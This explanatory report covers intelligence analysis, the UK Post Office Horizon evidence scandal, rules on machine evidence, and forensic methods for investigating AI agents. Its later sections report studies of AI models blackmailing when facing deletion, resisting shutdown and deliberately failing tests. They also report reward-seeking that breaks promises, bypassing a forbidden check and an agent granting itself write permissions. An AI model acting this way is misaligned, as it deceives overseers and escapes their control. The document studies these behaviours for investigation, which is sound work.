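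The public heard even less about the doubts. Butler's inquiry found "no evidence of deliberate distortion" in the British government's published dossier, according to DW's *Report Clears Blair, Assails British Intelligence* (2004). But the inquiry criticised the dossier for omitting warnings about the limits of the intelligence, and for prominently claiming that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes, RFE/RL (2004) reports. Blair did not mention that this claim concerned short-range battlefield weapons.

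### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on the first plausible explanation. In simplified form, the analyst:

1. lists all the reasonable explanations, preferably with colleagues
2. lists the evidence, including evidence that is missing
3. marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation
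4. sets aside items that fit every explanation equally well
5. tries to disprove the explanations, and favours the one with the least evidence against it
6. checks whether the answer depends on a few items that could be wrong or planted
7. reports how likely each explanation is, and what future events would change the answer

For the aluminium tubes, the matrix might have looked like this:

| Evidence | Tubes for centrifuges | Tubes for rockets |
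|---|---|---|
| The tubes could work in a centrifuge | Consistent | Consistent |
| Iraq bought them secretly | Consistent | Consistent |
| Iraq said they were for rockets | Consistent, as a cover story | Consistent |
| They matched rocket tubes declared in 1996 | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| The specifications seemed too strict for rockets | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The first three rows don't help decide between the explanations, although the CIA's side relied on all of them. Even the secrecy is uninformative, because sanctions also barred Iraq from importing such tubes for ordinary weapons. That leaves one item against each explanation, so counting doesn't settle the question, but the method does show an analyst what to check. The last row depends on what Iraqi rockets required, and an analyst who had found the Italian model would have had much less reason to think the specifications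 too strict.

The matrix also treats consistency as yes or no. Evidence can fit two explanations and still be three times as probable under one of them, a difference that a likelihood ratio would show. And the method considers only the explanations someone has listed. On the larger question of Iraq's weapons, nobody had suggested that Saddam had disarmed and was bluffing.

Experiments give the method little support. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues asked people to judge the cause of an explosion on an American battleship. The method reduced the tendency to favour an initial view only among people with no professional experience of analysis. In 2018 David Mandel and colleagues compared intelligence analysts trained in the method with untrained analysts from the same group. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly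 less accurate. A related study of 50 analysts found that those using the method skipped some of its steps.

Two simple corrections helped much more. Analysts often gave competing explanations probabilities that didn't add up to 100%. When Mandel and his colleagues adjusted the figures to total 100% and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%. The test problems were artificial, with known probabilities, and nobody was trying to deceive the analysts, so the improvement may be smaller in real work.

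### What "likely" means

In 1951 an American estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, later asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. Half a century later, Butler's inquiry found that readers of British intelligence thought "likely" and "probable" meant different things, while the analysts used them interchangeably.

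After the Iraq failure, Congress ordered American agencies to set common analytic standards. The resulting rules, Intelligence Community Directive 203, require analysts to describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain any change in their judgments. A 2015 revision also assigned a range to each probability term:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
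| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive bars analysts from combining a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because confidence describes the quality of the evidence. In 2002 the agencies said with "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and a reader could easily have taken this to mean the rebuilding was moderately likely.

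Numbers also let researchers check whether analysts are calibrated, that is, whether events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. In 2014, Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were very well calibrated and good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult or important questions. This is the opposite of the error on Iraq, but the results don't show that an Iraq-sized mistake is now unlikely. An analyst can be well calibrated over hundreds of forecasts and still be badly wrong about one that leads to a war. Forecasts about next year's events are also much easier to score than judgments about what a dictator has hidden.

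### Ukraine and the Hamas attack

American and British intelligence did much better before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 than they had on Iraq. Russia had gathered more than 150,000 troops near the border while denying that it planned to attack. In mid-February it announced that some were going home, a signal it could easily send whether or not it planned to invade. American officials replied that the force was still growing. They had also reported that Russia was moving blood supplies towards the border. Their agencies reportedly had intelligence about Russia's plans as well, so these indices may not fully explain their success.

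France's military chief later explained that his country's analysts had doubted Russia would invade Ukraine because an invasion would do Russia so much harm. They were right about the harm but wrong to assume that President Vladimir Putin saw it too. The Americans were right about his intention but overestimated his army, and many officials expected Kyiv to fall within days.

Israeli intelligence underestimated Hamas, the opposite of the mistake made on Iraq. On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters broke through the border from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year earlier, but officers thought it was beyond the group's abilities. When an analyst warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise resembled the plan, a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

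The Israeli army's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that the army had wrongly believed for years that Hamas was deterred and didn't want a large war. Hamas had encouraged this belief by staying out of fighting between Israel and the armed group Islamic Jihad in 2022 and 2023. This restraint looked like an index, because Hamas risked seeming weak to its own supporters. But a group preparing a much larger attack could easily accept that risk, and staying out of the fighting also gave Hamas more time to prepare.

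## When can a machine's record of events be trusted?

Courts tend to trust computer records because computers don't deceive or forget as people do. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, the people who run local post offices, of theft, fraud or false accounting. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) says the evidence came from Horizon, accounting software that turned out to be faulty. Fujitsu supplied it to the Post Office, which brought most of the prosecutions itself.

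Horizon kept a running total of the cash and stamps each branch should have had. If the subpostmaster counted less, Horizon showed a shortfall, and the Post Office usually demanded the money from her. Software faults caused some of these shortfalls. In one fault, the screen froze when a subpostmaster confirmed a delivery of cash, and each further press of the Enter key recorded the same delivery again. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, Horizon recorded £32,000 when only £8,000 had arrived, which made the branch appear £24,000 short.

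Some subpostmasters signed accounts they knew to be wrong so they could open their branches the next morning, and the Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting. Many pleaded guilty, and Toglia and colleagues note that appealing after a guilty plea is extremely difficult.

In the 11 years before 1999, courts convicted only about 90 subpostmasters, mostly after Horizon came into use in 1996. The average then rose from about 8 convictions a year to more than 50. The rise did little to show whether Horizon was catching thieves who used to escape, as the Post Office could conclude, or whether the software was faulty, because either would produce a sudden increase in apparent theft.

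Even when software is right nearly all the time, many of the people its records incriminate may be innocent. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software creates a large false shortfall in 1 of every 10,000 balances, or about 14 a year. If dishonest subpostmasters cause another 14, about half the people with large shortfalls are innocent.

### The presumption that computers work

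Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its output in court. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, as the Post Office was introducing Horizon. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

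A defendant can rebut the presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that they are unlikely to have the necessary evidence without access to the system. Courts often refuse to order the other side to disclose that evidence, according to IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020). In the Horizon cases, the prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, but in practice a subpostmaster who couldn't explain a shortfall had to show that the system was wrong.

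Lawyers for Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, asked repeatedly for more records from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Shortly before her trial in 2010, Post Office lawyers received a report of a bug that had corrupted the accounts of other branches, but the defence never saw it. The jury convicted her of stealing £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who gave evidence for the prosecution had failed to mention bugs he knew about. Convicted subpostmasters did not learn of this advice until 2020.

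Courts began overturning the convictions after 555 claimants sued the Post Office. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs had caused false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed most of the rest on 24 May 2024. Parliament did not examine the cases one by one, so it may have cleared a few people who had stolen money.

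The Act left out prosecutions by the government's benefits department. That department had prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters, and its reviews of those cases were still delayed in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). Fewer than 30 other cases involve Capture, an earlier program that ran from floppy disks. In March 2026 the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal.

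The presumption appears to have outlasted the convictions. The government asked for views on it in January 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing it, which would have required courts to be satisfied that computer evidence was reliable when someone reasonably challenged it. She withdrew the proposal after meetings with a minister who preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly in force since October, leaves the parts on expert evidence and hearsay unchanged.

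The main worry about abolition is that, with computers everywhere, courts could waste days proving that ordinary devices work. Chakrabarti's proposal largely avoided this by admitting any computer evidence that nobody challenged. Lord Arbuthnot, who supported it, added that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. Criminal courts in both countries continue to function.

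### What makes a record good evidence

Horizon was weak in every respect that matters for a machine's record:

| What a good record needs | Why it matters | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A missing entry may contain the innocent explanation | The Post Office often prosecuted without getting the detailed audit data that Fujitsu held |
| Protection from alteration | Otherwise the record may show what someone did to it later | Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely |
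| A known error rate | Without one, nobody can say how strong the evidence is | Juries heard no measured rate of false shortfalls |
| Disclosure of faults | The accused can check whether a known fault explains the entry | Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, but defendants did not see it |
| Independence | The keeper of the record may gain from one reading of it | The Post Office investigated, prosecuted and claimed the missing money |

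Engineers can protect a record from alteration quite well. One method adds to each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the code before it. Anyone who changes an old entry has to change every later code, and a copy of the latest code held by an outsider will expose the change. But this only proves that nobody has altered the record since the computer made it. The method would have preserved the false cash deliveries recorded at Dalmellington. A separate record of how much cash was sent to the branch was a better check, because the faulty software had not produced it.

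### The American proposal for AI evidence

In the United States, Rule 702 on expert witnesses requires judges to check the methods of an expert who relies on AI. But a lawyer might avoid that check by presenting a face-recognition program's output through a witness who only ran the program. A proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to AI output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person.

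The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, published a first version of proposed Rule 707, on machine-generated evidence, in August 2025. Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that prosecutors were already using such evidence. In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft to AI evidence and added that the side offering it must ordinarily provide an expert to explain the system, but it decided not to publish the new version for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says the earliest the rule could take effect is more than three years away. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing"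 the project.

The draft's explanatory note would be useful to judges even without the rule. It suggests asking what records a system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce the system's output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. The note also suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it, which is nearly the opposite of the English presumption. Rule 707 might not have helped the subpostmasters, though, because a running cash balance isn't obviously an expert opinion.

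A record can also be forged. Under another draft, Rule 901(c), anyone who claims that AI fabricated a piece of evidence would have to produce some evidence to support the claim. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding this draft in reserve, partly because only 15 judges in a survey said they had dealt with the problem.

### How investigators reconstruct an air crash

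Air-accident investigators have good recorders but don't rely on them alone. On 1 June 2009, an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its recorders lay on the seabed for almost two years, so France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, began with floating wreckage and 24 automatic messages from the aircraft. The messages showed that its airspeed readings had become inconsistent. The crushed floor and galley parts showed that it had hit the water almost flat, falling fast.

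When searchers found the recorders in 2011, investigators learned that ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. A pilot had then pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. Investigators fed his control movements into a computer model of the aircraft, and the model followed much the same path as the real flight. This was good evidence that his movements explained the fall without any further mechanical failure.

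The recorders could not show why he kept the nose up. They did not even store all the readings and guidance displayed on his side of the cockpit, so investigators weren't sure what he saw. The BEA recommended that future recorders store this information.

Under international rules, the only purpose of these investigations is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Pilots and engineers are more likely to admit mistakes to someone who isn't trying to punish them. Investigators are also freer to look beyond the person who made the last mistake, for instance at training or the design of a warning. American law bars lawyers from using the accident board's conclusions in a suit for damages. Police and prosecutors can still investigate for themselves and seek punishment, and France put both Air France and Airbus on trial for manslaughter.

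### Replaying what an AI agent did

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending emails. Its operator can record far more than a flight recorder does, because everything the model reads and writes passes through software. To replay an incident, investigators need:

- the exact version of the model and its settings
- the full transcript, including its instructions and any reasoning text
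- every action it took with a tool, and the result that came back
- a snapshot of the files as they were before the incident

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats the transcript and file snapshots as the minimum record. The log should also be stored where the agent can't change it. This is a practical concern, since one user reported that a Gemini agent had edited a settings file to give itself permission to write to files it was only supposed to read.

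Language models generate text partly at random, so a single replay of an incident may not reproduce what happened. Investigators have to run the same situation many times and count how often the model does the same thing.

Outside services often make an exact replay impossible. A web page may have changed since the incident, and an agent that emails a supplier again may get a different reply or cause a second order. Investigators can give the model the saved results instead, but only while it repeats its original actions. If it searches for a different phrase, the log contains no result to return. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests using another language model to simulate the missing result, but an inaccurate result could change the behaviour under investigation, and an implausible one could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Investigators can test the model's motives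 by changing one feature of the situation at a time, and they can learn more from these tests when the replay closely matches the original incident.

### Incidents collected from public posts

Outsiders rarely see a company's logs, so Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for evidence of scheming in posts on the social network X from October 2025 to March 2026. They define scheming as a system's covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend.

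| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that mentioned AI and misbehaviour or alarm, with an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a first check by a cheap language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates | 698 |

The final figure counts 698 incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues call "scheming-related", a category broader than scheming because it includes disobedience without concealment. Of these, 516 got the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about the report's credibility. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, volunteers who maintain a popular programming library rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post attacking the person responsible. The agent's owner later released its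 instructions, which had not explicitly called for anything like this.

The researchers told Claude to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, but a post often has too little information to distinguish an error from scheming. In one incident, a user asked Google's Antigravity coding tool to clear a cache, and it erased his entire D: drive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues themselves say the tool misinterpreted the request, which would make this a mistake, not misalignment. In another, Claude twice told a user that it had saved files when it hadn't. It may have been deceiving him or may have wrongly treated the task as done, and a screenshot would look the same either way. Screenshots are also easy to fake or crop.

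To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 of the posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Claude's agreement with their combined scores was 0.77. Claude therefore applied the scoring guide much as the experts did, but nobody knew what had actually happened in the incidents. Several incidents also involved Claude models, so Claude was not an entirely independent judge.

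The number of incidents in the collection rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first check rose by a factor of 1.7. Agents may have been behaving worse, or more people may have been using them and posting better evidence. Nobody can calculate how often agents misbehaved without knowing how many tasks they performed each month. The collection is more useful for showing that behaviour previously seen mainly in experiments also happens in ordinary use.

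### A disputed discovery

Good records could also help settle where an AI system's idea came from. Suppose a company announces that its AI agents have searched DNA databases and found a new enzyme system. A university team replies that it had already found the system and discussed the unpublished work with the company's model. The company answers that it doesn't train the model on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them.

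The similarity alone would be fairly weak evidence that the team's work influenced the search, because two groups can independently find the same real enzymes. A shared mistake or the same arbitrary boundary would be much stronger evidence.

Checking each possible route requires different records. The dates of the team's conversations and a full list of the model's training data would show whether the model could have learned of the work in training. Logs of who opened users' conversations would show whether the company's biologists had seen it, provided the logs covered every means of access. The agents' instructions and transcripts, including those from any earlier attempts, would show how much people had guided the search. The company would hold most of these records, so an outside examiner would need access to them and to the university team's dated notes. If the instructions pointed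 the agents towards this enzyme system before the search began, the agents didn't find it unaided, but the examiner would still have to find out where the people who wrote the instructions got the idea.

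## How can investigators find out why an AI system acted as it did?

A company's logs may prove that its AI agent deleted the software that monitors it, but not show why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* explains that the company's next step should depend on the reason. If the agent was only trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape supervision, it would probably get around the filter, and the company would need much more expensive safeguards.

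### What "intent" could mean for a machine

Courts infer intent from conduct, but they assume that the conduct comes from a human mind. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, drops this assumption and turns the categories of criminal law into conditions that a program could meet. An agent directly intends a result if:

- it could have acted differently
- it can observe or infer the result
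- it foresees that its action could cause the result
- it aims at the result, or could have chosen an action that it thought less likely to cause it

An agent can intend a result that is unlikely or never happens. It also intends a side effect, in a weaker sense that lawyers call oblique intent, if it thinks the side effect is almost certain to follow. Ashton's example is someone who hides an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The bomber doesn't want to kill the passengers, and the bomb may well fail, but if the plan works their deaths are almost certain. Ashton expects AI systems to do harm more often as a side effect than as a goal, because they pursue one objective and lack common sense.

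The condition about alternative actions is too broad. A self-driving car could always make a crash less likely by staying in the garage, so a car that foresaw any risk of a crash would count as intending one. Ashton raises this problem for designers who use the definition to control a machine, but it is just as serious for a court, because the definition would treat recklessness as intent.

Ashton is optimistic about the evidence because an expert can inspect an algorithm to see what probability it assigned to a result, whereas a court can't look inside a defendant's head. This works for a program that calculates explicit probabilities, but a language model doesn't keep a list of how likely each result is. Ashton also warns that people's skill at judging what another person should have known probably doesn't carry over to algorithms.

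In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay propose letting courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without determining what happens inside the system. They note that the law already attributes intent to companies, which have no minds, because this helps to assign responsibility. Courts would consider how independently the system acts, whether it persists when obstructed, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain and how risky its setting is. Independence and persistence are evidence of what the system was trying to do, while the other factors are mostly reasons to hold somebody liable.

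Researchers tested an agent's persistence by asking it to build a web server with a login system and sabotaging its work with missing software, blocked files and similar faults. In 50 trials, the agent hardly ever just repeated a failed command, and it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. This is good evidence of purpose. But the user had assigned the purpose, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would knowingly do something its user didn't want.

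Gervais and Nay would hold people responsible for the system's conduct, much as the law holds employers responsible for their employees. Another approach is to look for the programmer's intent. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case that Ashton discusses, a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to make deals at about 250 times the going rate. The exchange cancelled the deals and claimed they were a mistake that the other side had exploited. The program always responded the same way to the same input, so the judges asked what its programmer had known when setting the price nine months earlier. The exchange lost because nobody could show that the programmer expected that only a mistaken trader would accept that price. This approach is much less useful if a system learned its behaviour in training, since perhaps no human foresaw it.

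The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should treat AI programs as risky agents that lack intentions. A court can then ask whether the people responsible took reasonable care. The answer is probably enough to decide who should compensate a victim, but it doesn't help a developer predict what the system will do next.

### Misalignment and mistakes

Investigators of AI models use a simpler distinction between misalignment and mistakes, based on whether the system knew it was going against its user's wishes. In criminal law terms, this tests for knowledge rather than purpose.

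The distinction leaves out recklessness. Anthropic investigated cases in which its model Claude Mythos Preview had completed tasks by methods its users would not have approved, and attributed them to excessive eagerness to finish the job. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists such eagerness among its benign explanations. But a driver who takes dangerous risks because he is eager to arrive hasn't simply made a mistake. Similarly, a model that suspects its user would object and goes ahead without asking belongs somewhere between the two categories.

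Even a record of a model's reasoning may not clearly show what the model knew. For *BAITBENCH* (2026), researchers gave seven AI agents machine-learning tasks with an optional shortcut that offered a high score without the intended work. The agents did not take the shortcut in 42.9% of runs. When they clearly took it, another language model checked whether their text showed awareness of what they were doing. For six agents, the text showed awareness in at least 88% of these runs, but for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 it did so in only about half.

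An AI system can be aware that it is taking a shortcut without being aware that the user would object. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 78% of the runs in which it cheated and questioned its validity in 1%. It may have assumed that the user wanted only a high score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the shortcut's validity in 35% of such runs but submitted the result anyway, which is much closer to knowing misconduct.

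### How model forensics works

Model forensics is the investigation of why an AI model took a concerning action. *Model Incrimination* sets out a method, which the researchers practised on six tasks in which models misbehave:

1. Read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers, and list the explanations it suggests.
2. Test each explanation by changing the instructions or the surroundings and running the task again.
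3. Accept an explanation only if independent tests agree, because nobody has an answer sheet.

Investigators treat a model's written reasoning as a lead to follow up, much as a detective treats a suspect's remark. The reasoning doesn't always match what caused the model's action, and it differs each time the model writes it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single chain of thought is therefore not enough to find causes. They measure the influence of part of the text by keeping that part, having the model rewrite the rest many times, and seeing how the results change.

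Investigators can use the same technique to find the decisive moment in a long incident. Suppose an agent deleted a file at step 40. When investigators restart it 100 times from step 20, it deletes the file in 5 runs. When they restart it 100 times from step 30, it deletes the file in 80 runs. Something between those steps made the deletion likely, and they can narrow it down by restarting from step 25.

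Investigators can easily rerun a situation with one feature changed, which is called a counterfactual test, but it is hard to change only that feature. Deleting a threatening sentence from a model's instructions, for example, also makes them shorter and perhaps less dramatic, so any change in the model's behaviour may not be due to the missing threat. This is one reason to require several tests. The tests should have different weaknesses, because a shared one, such as the model recognising them all as tests, could distort every result.

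### The agent that avoided work

One of the six cases concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model. Researchers asked it to add an automatic check to a software library and then save a small change. The library already contained many errors of the kind the check detects, so the check blocked the change. Kimi could fix all the errors or bypass the check. Its instructions prohibited bypassing the check, but it did so in 13% of runs.

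Kimi's reasoning text often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", which suggested laziness. If laziness was the cause, Kimi should have taken fewer shortcuts when there was less work to avoid, and the rate did fall steadily as the researchers reduced the number of errors. They also considered whether Kimi had misunderstood the task. If it had, it should sometimes have said that the errors ought to stay when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did.

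These results are good evidence that Kimi took the shortcut to avoid effort, but they don't show that it knew its user would disapprove. In some runs it persuaded itself that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

The researchers therefore gave Kimi a chance to hide what it had done by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would check. A narrow review would miss the workaround. If Kimi knew it had done wrong, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after cheating than after fixing the errors, but it did not.

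Finding no cover-up is weak evidence of innocence, because Kimi may have recognised the test or failed to see that a narrow review would protect it. It may also be willing to cut corners but not to hide it, like an employee who leaves early and says so. Suppose the test had a 40% chance of revealing a cover-up by a model that knew it had done wrong. Finding nothing would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.6, which lowers a 50% probability that Kimi knew to about 38%. If the test had a 90% chance, the probability would fall to about 9%. Investigators could measure the test's sensitivity by trying it on a model trained to conceal its misconduct.

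In another case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write instructions that would help an older model solve mathematics problems. Instead, it often copied the answers to the practice problems into the instructions. It stopped when researchers made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. They concluded that it had shown poor judgement, but a model that knew it was cheating might also stop if it were questioned about it after every turn.

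### When one cause hides another

Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email asking investors for money. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main customer, a government agency in Myanmar, used the company's product to track an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model disclosed the problem, for instance by adding a warning to the email. Aditya and Gerson then removed possible reasons for the model to disclose it.

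| Version of the files | Runs with disclosure |
|---|---|
| Original | 65% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several kinds of reason removed together | About 3% |
| Legal review replaced with harmless content | 0% |

Ethical content had about three times as much effect as any other single factor. Removing either the legal concerns or the risk to investors lowered the rate by only about 10 percentage points. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but lowered the rate once several other reasons were gone.

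Testing one factor at a time can miss a cause. Suppose a model discloses a problem whenever it has an ethical or a legal reason to do so, and in this case it has both. An investigator who removes each reason separately will see no change, because the other is enough to produce the disclosure, and may conclude that neither matters. Courts face the same difficulty when two people each fire a fatal shot, since the victim would have died even if only one of them had fired.

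The model's disclosure rate also depended on the recipient. It disclosed the problem in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, 29% when writing to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Aditya and Gerson infer that the model responded to how much money the recipient had at stake, since a model guided only by ethics would have disclosed at more similar rates. Another possible explanation is that a board, unlike a reporter, is entitled to read an internal legal review.

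The case also shows that misalignment, as investigators define it, is not always wrongdoing. The user had asked for the most compelling pitch possible. A model that knowingly spoils the pitch to warn investors goes against its user's wishes, though many people would approve.

### Blackmail, shutdown and deliberate failure

Counterfactual tests have changed the interpretation of several alarming results. In one well-known kind of experiment, a model facing deletion can blackmail the person responsible. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 86% of runs when its instructions told it to consider what its situation implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". The rate fell to 18% when Hopman and colleagues removed this instruction. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had almost no effect on whether it blackmailed anyone.

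The first result shows that the instruction caused most of the blackmail, but not that the model was confused. A person urged to commit blackmail may still know that it is wrong. Even without the instruction, the 18% rate of blackmail is alarming.

The reanalysis of shutdown resistance is more reassuring. Models solving mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Many people interpreted this as self-preservation, but Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected that the models were unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority, the resistance disappeared. If the models had been trying to preserve themselves, they would have had as much reason to resist after the clarification as before.

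It is harder to explain why models sometimes fail a test on purpose. In one experiment, a model finds documents saying that a high score in mathematics will affect whether its developer deploys it, and then gives wrong answers. DeepSeek R1 often read the documents as an instruction to do badly, which would mean it failed because it misunderstood them.

Researchers disagree about whether confusion also explains the same behaviour in OpenAI's o3. Two different changes to the set-up each stopped o3 from underperforming, although neither included an instruction to do its best. Supporters of the confusion explanation consider this significant evidence. Others reply that investigators should be as cautious about concluding that a model was confused as about concluding that it was misaligned. This caution is reasonable because a change can stop the behaviour by clearing up a misunderstanding or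 by removing a motive, and the scores look the same either way.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which alarming AI behaviour had a benign explanation. The researchers chose the cases to show that such explanations exist, so the list can't show how common they are.

### Does the model want to please its grader?

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. A grader, usually an automated process, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

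*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to test whether an AI model acts to earn reward. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish their task only by breaking that promise.

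| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. The researchers used versions of o3 without safety training, so these figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released. Across 14 coding tests, versions from later in training also tended to side more with the grader, though the strength of the trend varied.

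A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains why the method needs two copies of the model. If a single model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code and starts using it, it may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have concluded that users like the style, or be using it because it has read about it so often. Teaching one copy that the grader and another authority have opposite preferences, and teaching the other copy the same preferences swapped, largely rules out these alternatives.

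The researchers also tested the method on models whose preferences they knew, by training three copies of an open model, one each to favour the user, the grader and OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model favoured. Such checks are rare in research on AI motives, and this one makes the results for o3 much more credible. The method still can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being retrained.

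### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It matters especially in research on motives because, as UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains, investigators need to know whether a model will misbehave rather than whether it can. A model that can pick a lock in a test can also do so elsewhere, but it may behave honestly in the test only because it thinks someone is watching.

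Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs into their models partly because some models, when told the grader's preference in the instructions, identified it as a trap and chose the answer that would make them look good.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. Some of Google's Gemini models have recognised that a test was designed to detect a particular bad action and then deliberately taken it, apparently because they thought the test required it. Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated its surroundings as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences. An investigator who knows only that a model suspected a test therefore can't tell whether the result makes the model look better or worse than it is.

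Aditya and Gerson separate evaluation awareness from simulation awareness, in which a model notices that its surroundings seem artificial but doesn't work out what the test is measuring. Without knowing that, it has no clear way to cheat. In their email experiment, Kimi K2.5 mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it behaved almost the same in those runs as in the others. This is mildly reassuring, but the model may have had suspicions that it never wrote down.

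A more realistic test gives a model less reason to suspect that it is being tested. The test should also leave the model an honest way to complete the task, make the user's wishes clear and avoid instructions that push the model towards misconduct. The blackmail experiment with the instruction about goals does not meet the last condition. Even a realistic test may be weak evidence of how common a behaviour is. Anthropic warns that its estimates come from a deliberate search for interesting failures, often using scenarios tailored to the models being tested.

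### How much evidence a claim needs

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe once signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and her trainers thought she had invented a name for it. She may only have been naming the water and then the bird. Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of scheming also rely on striking anecdotes and describe behaviour in terms of human thoughts without enough evidence.

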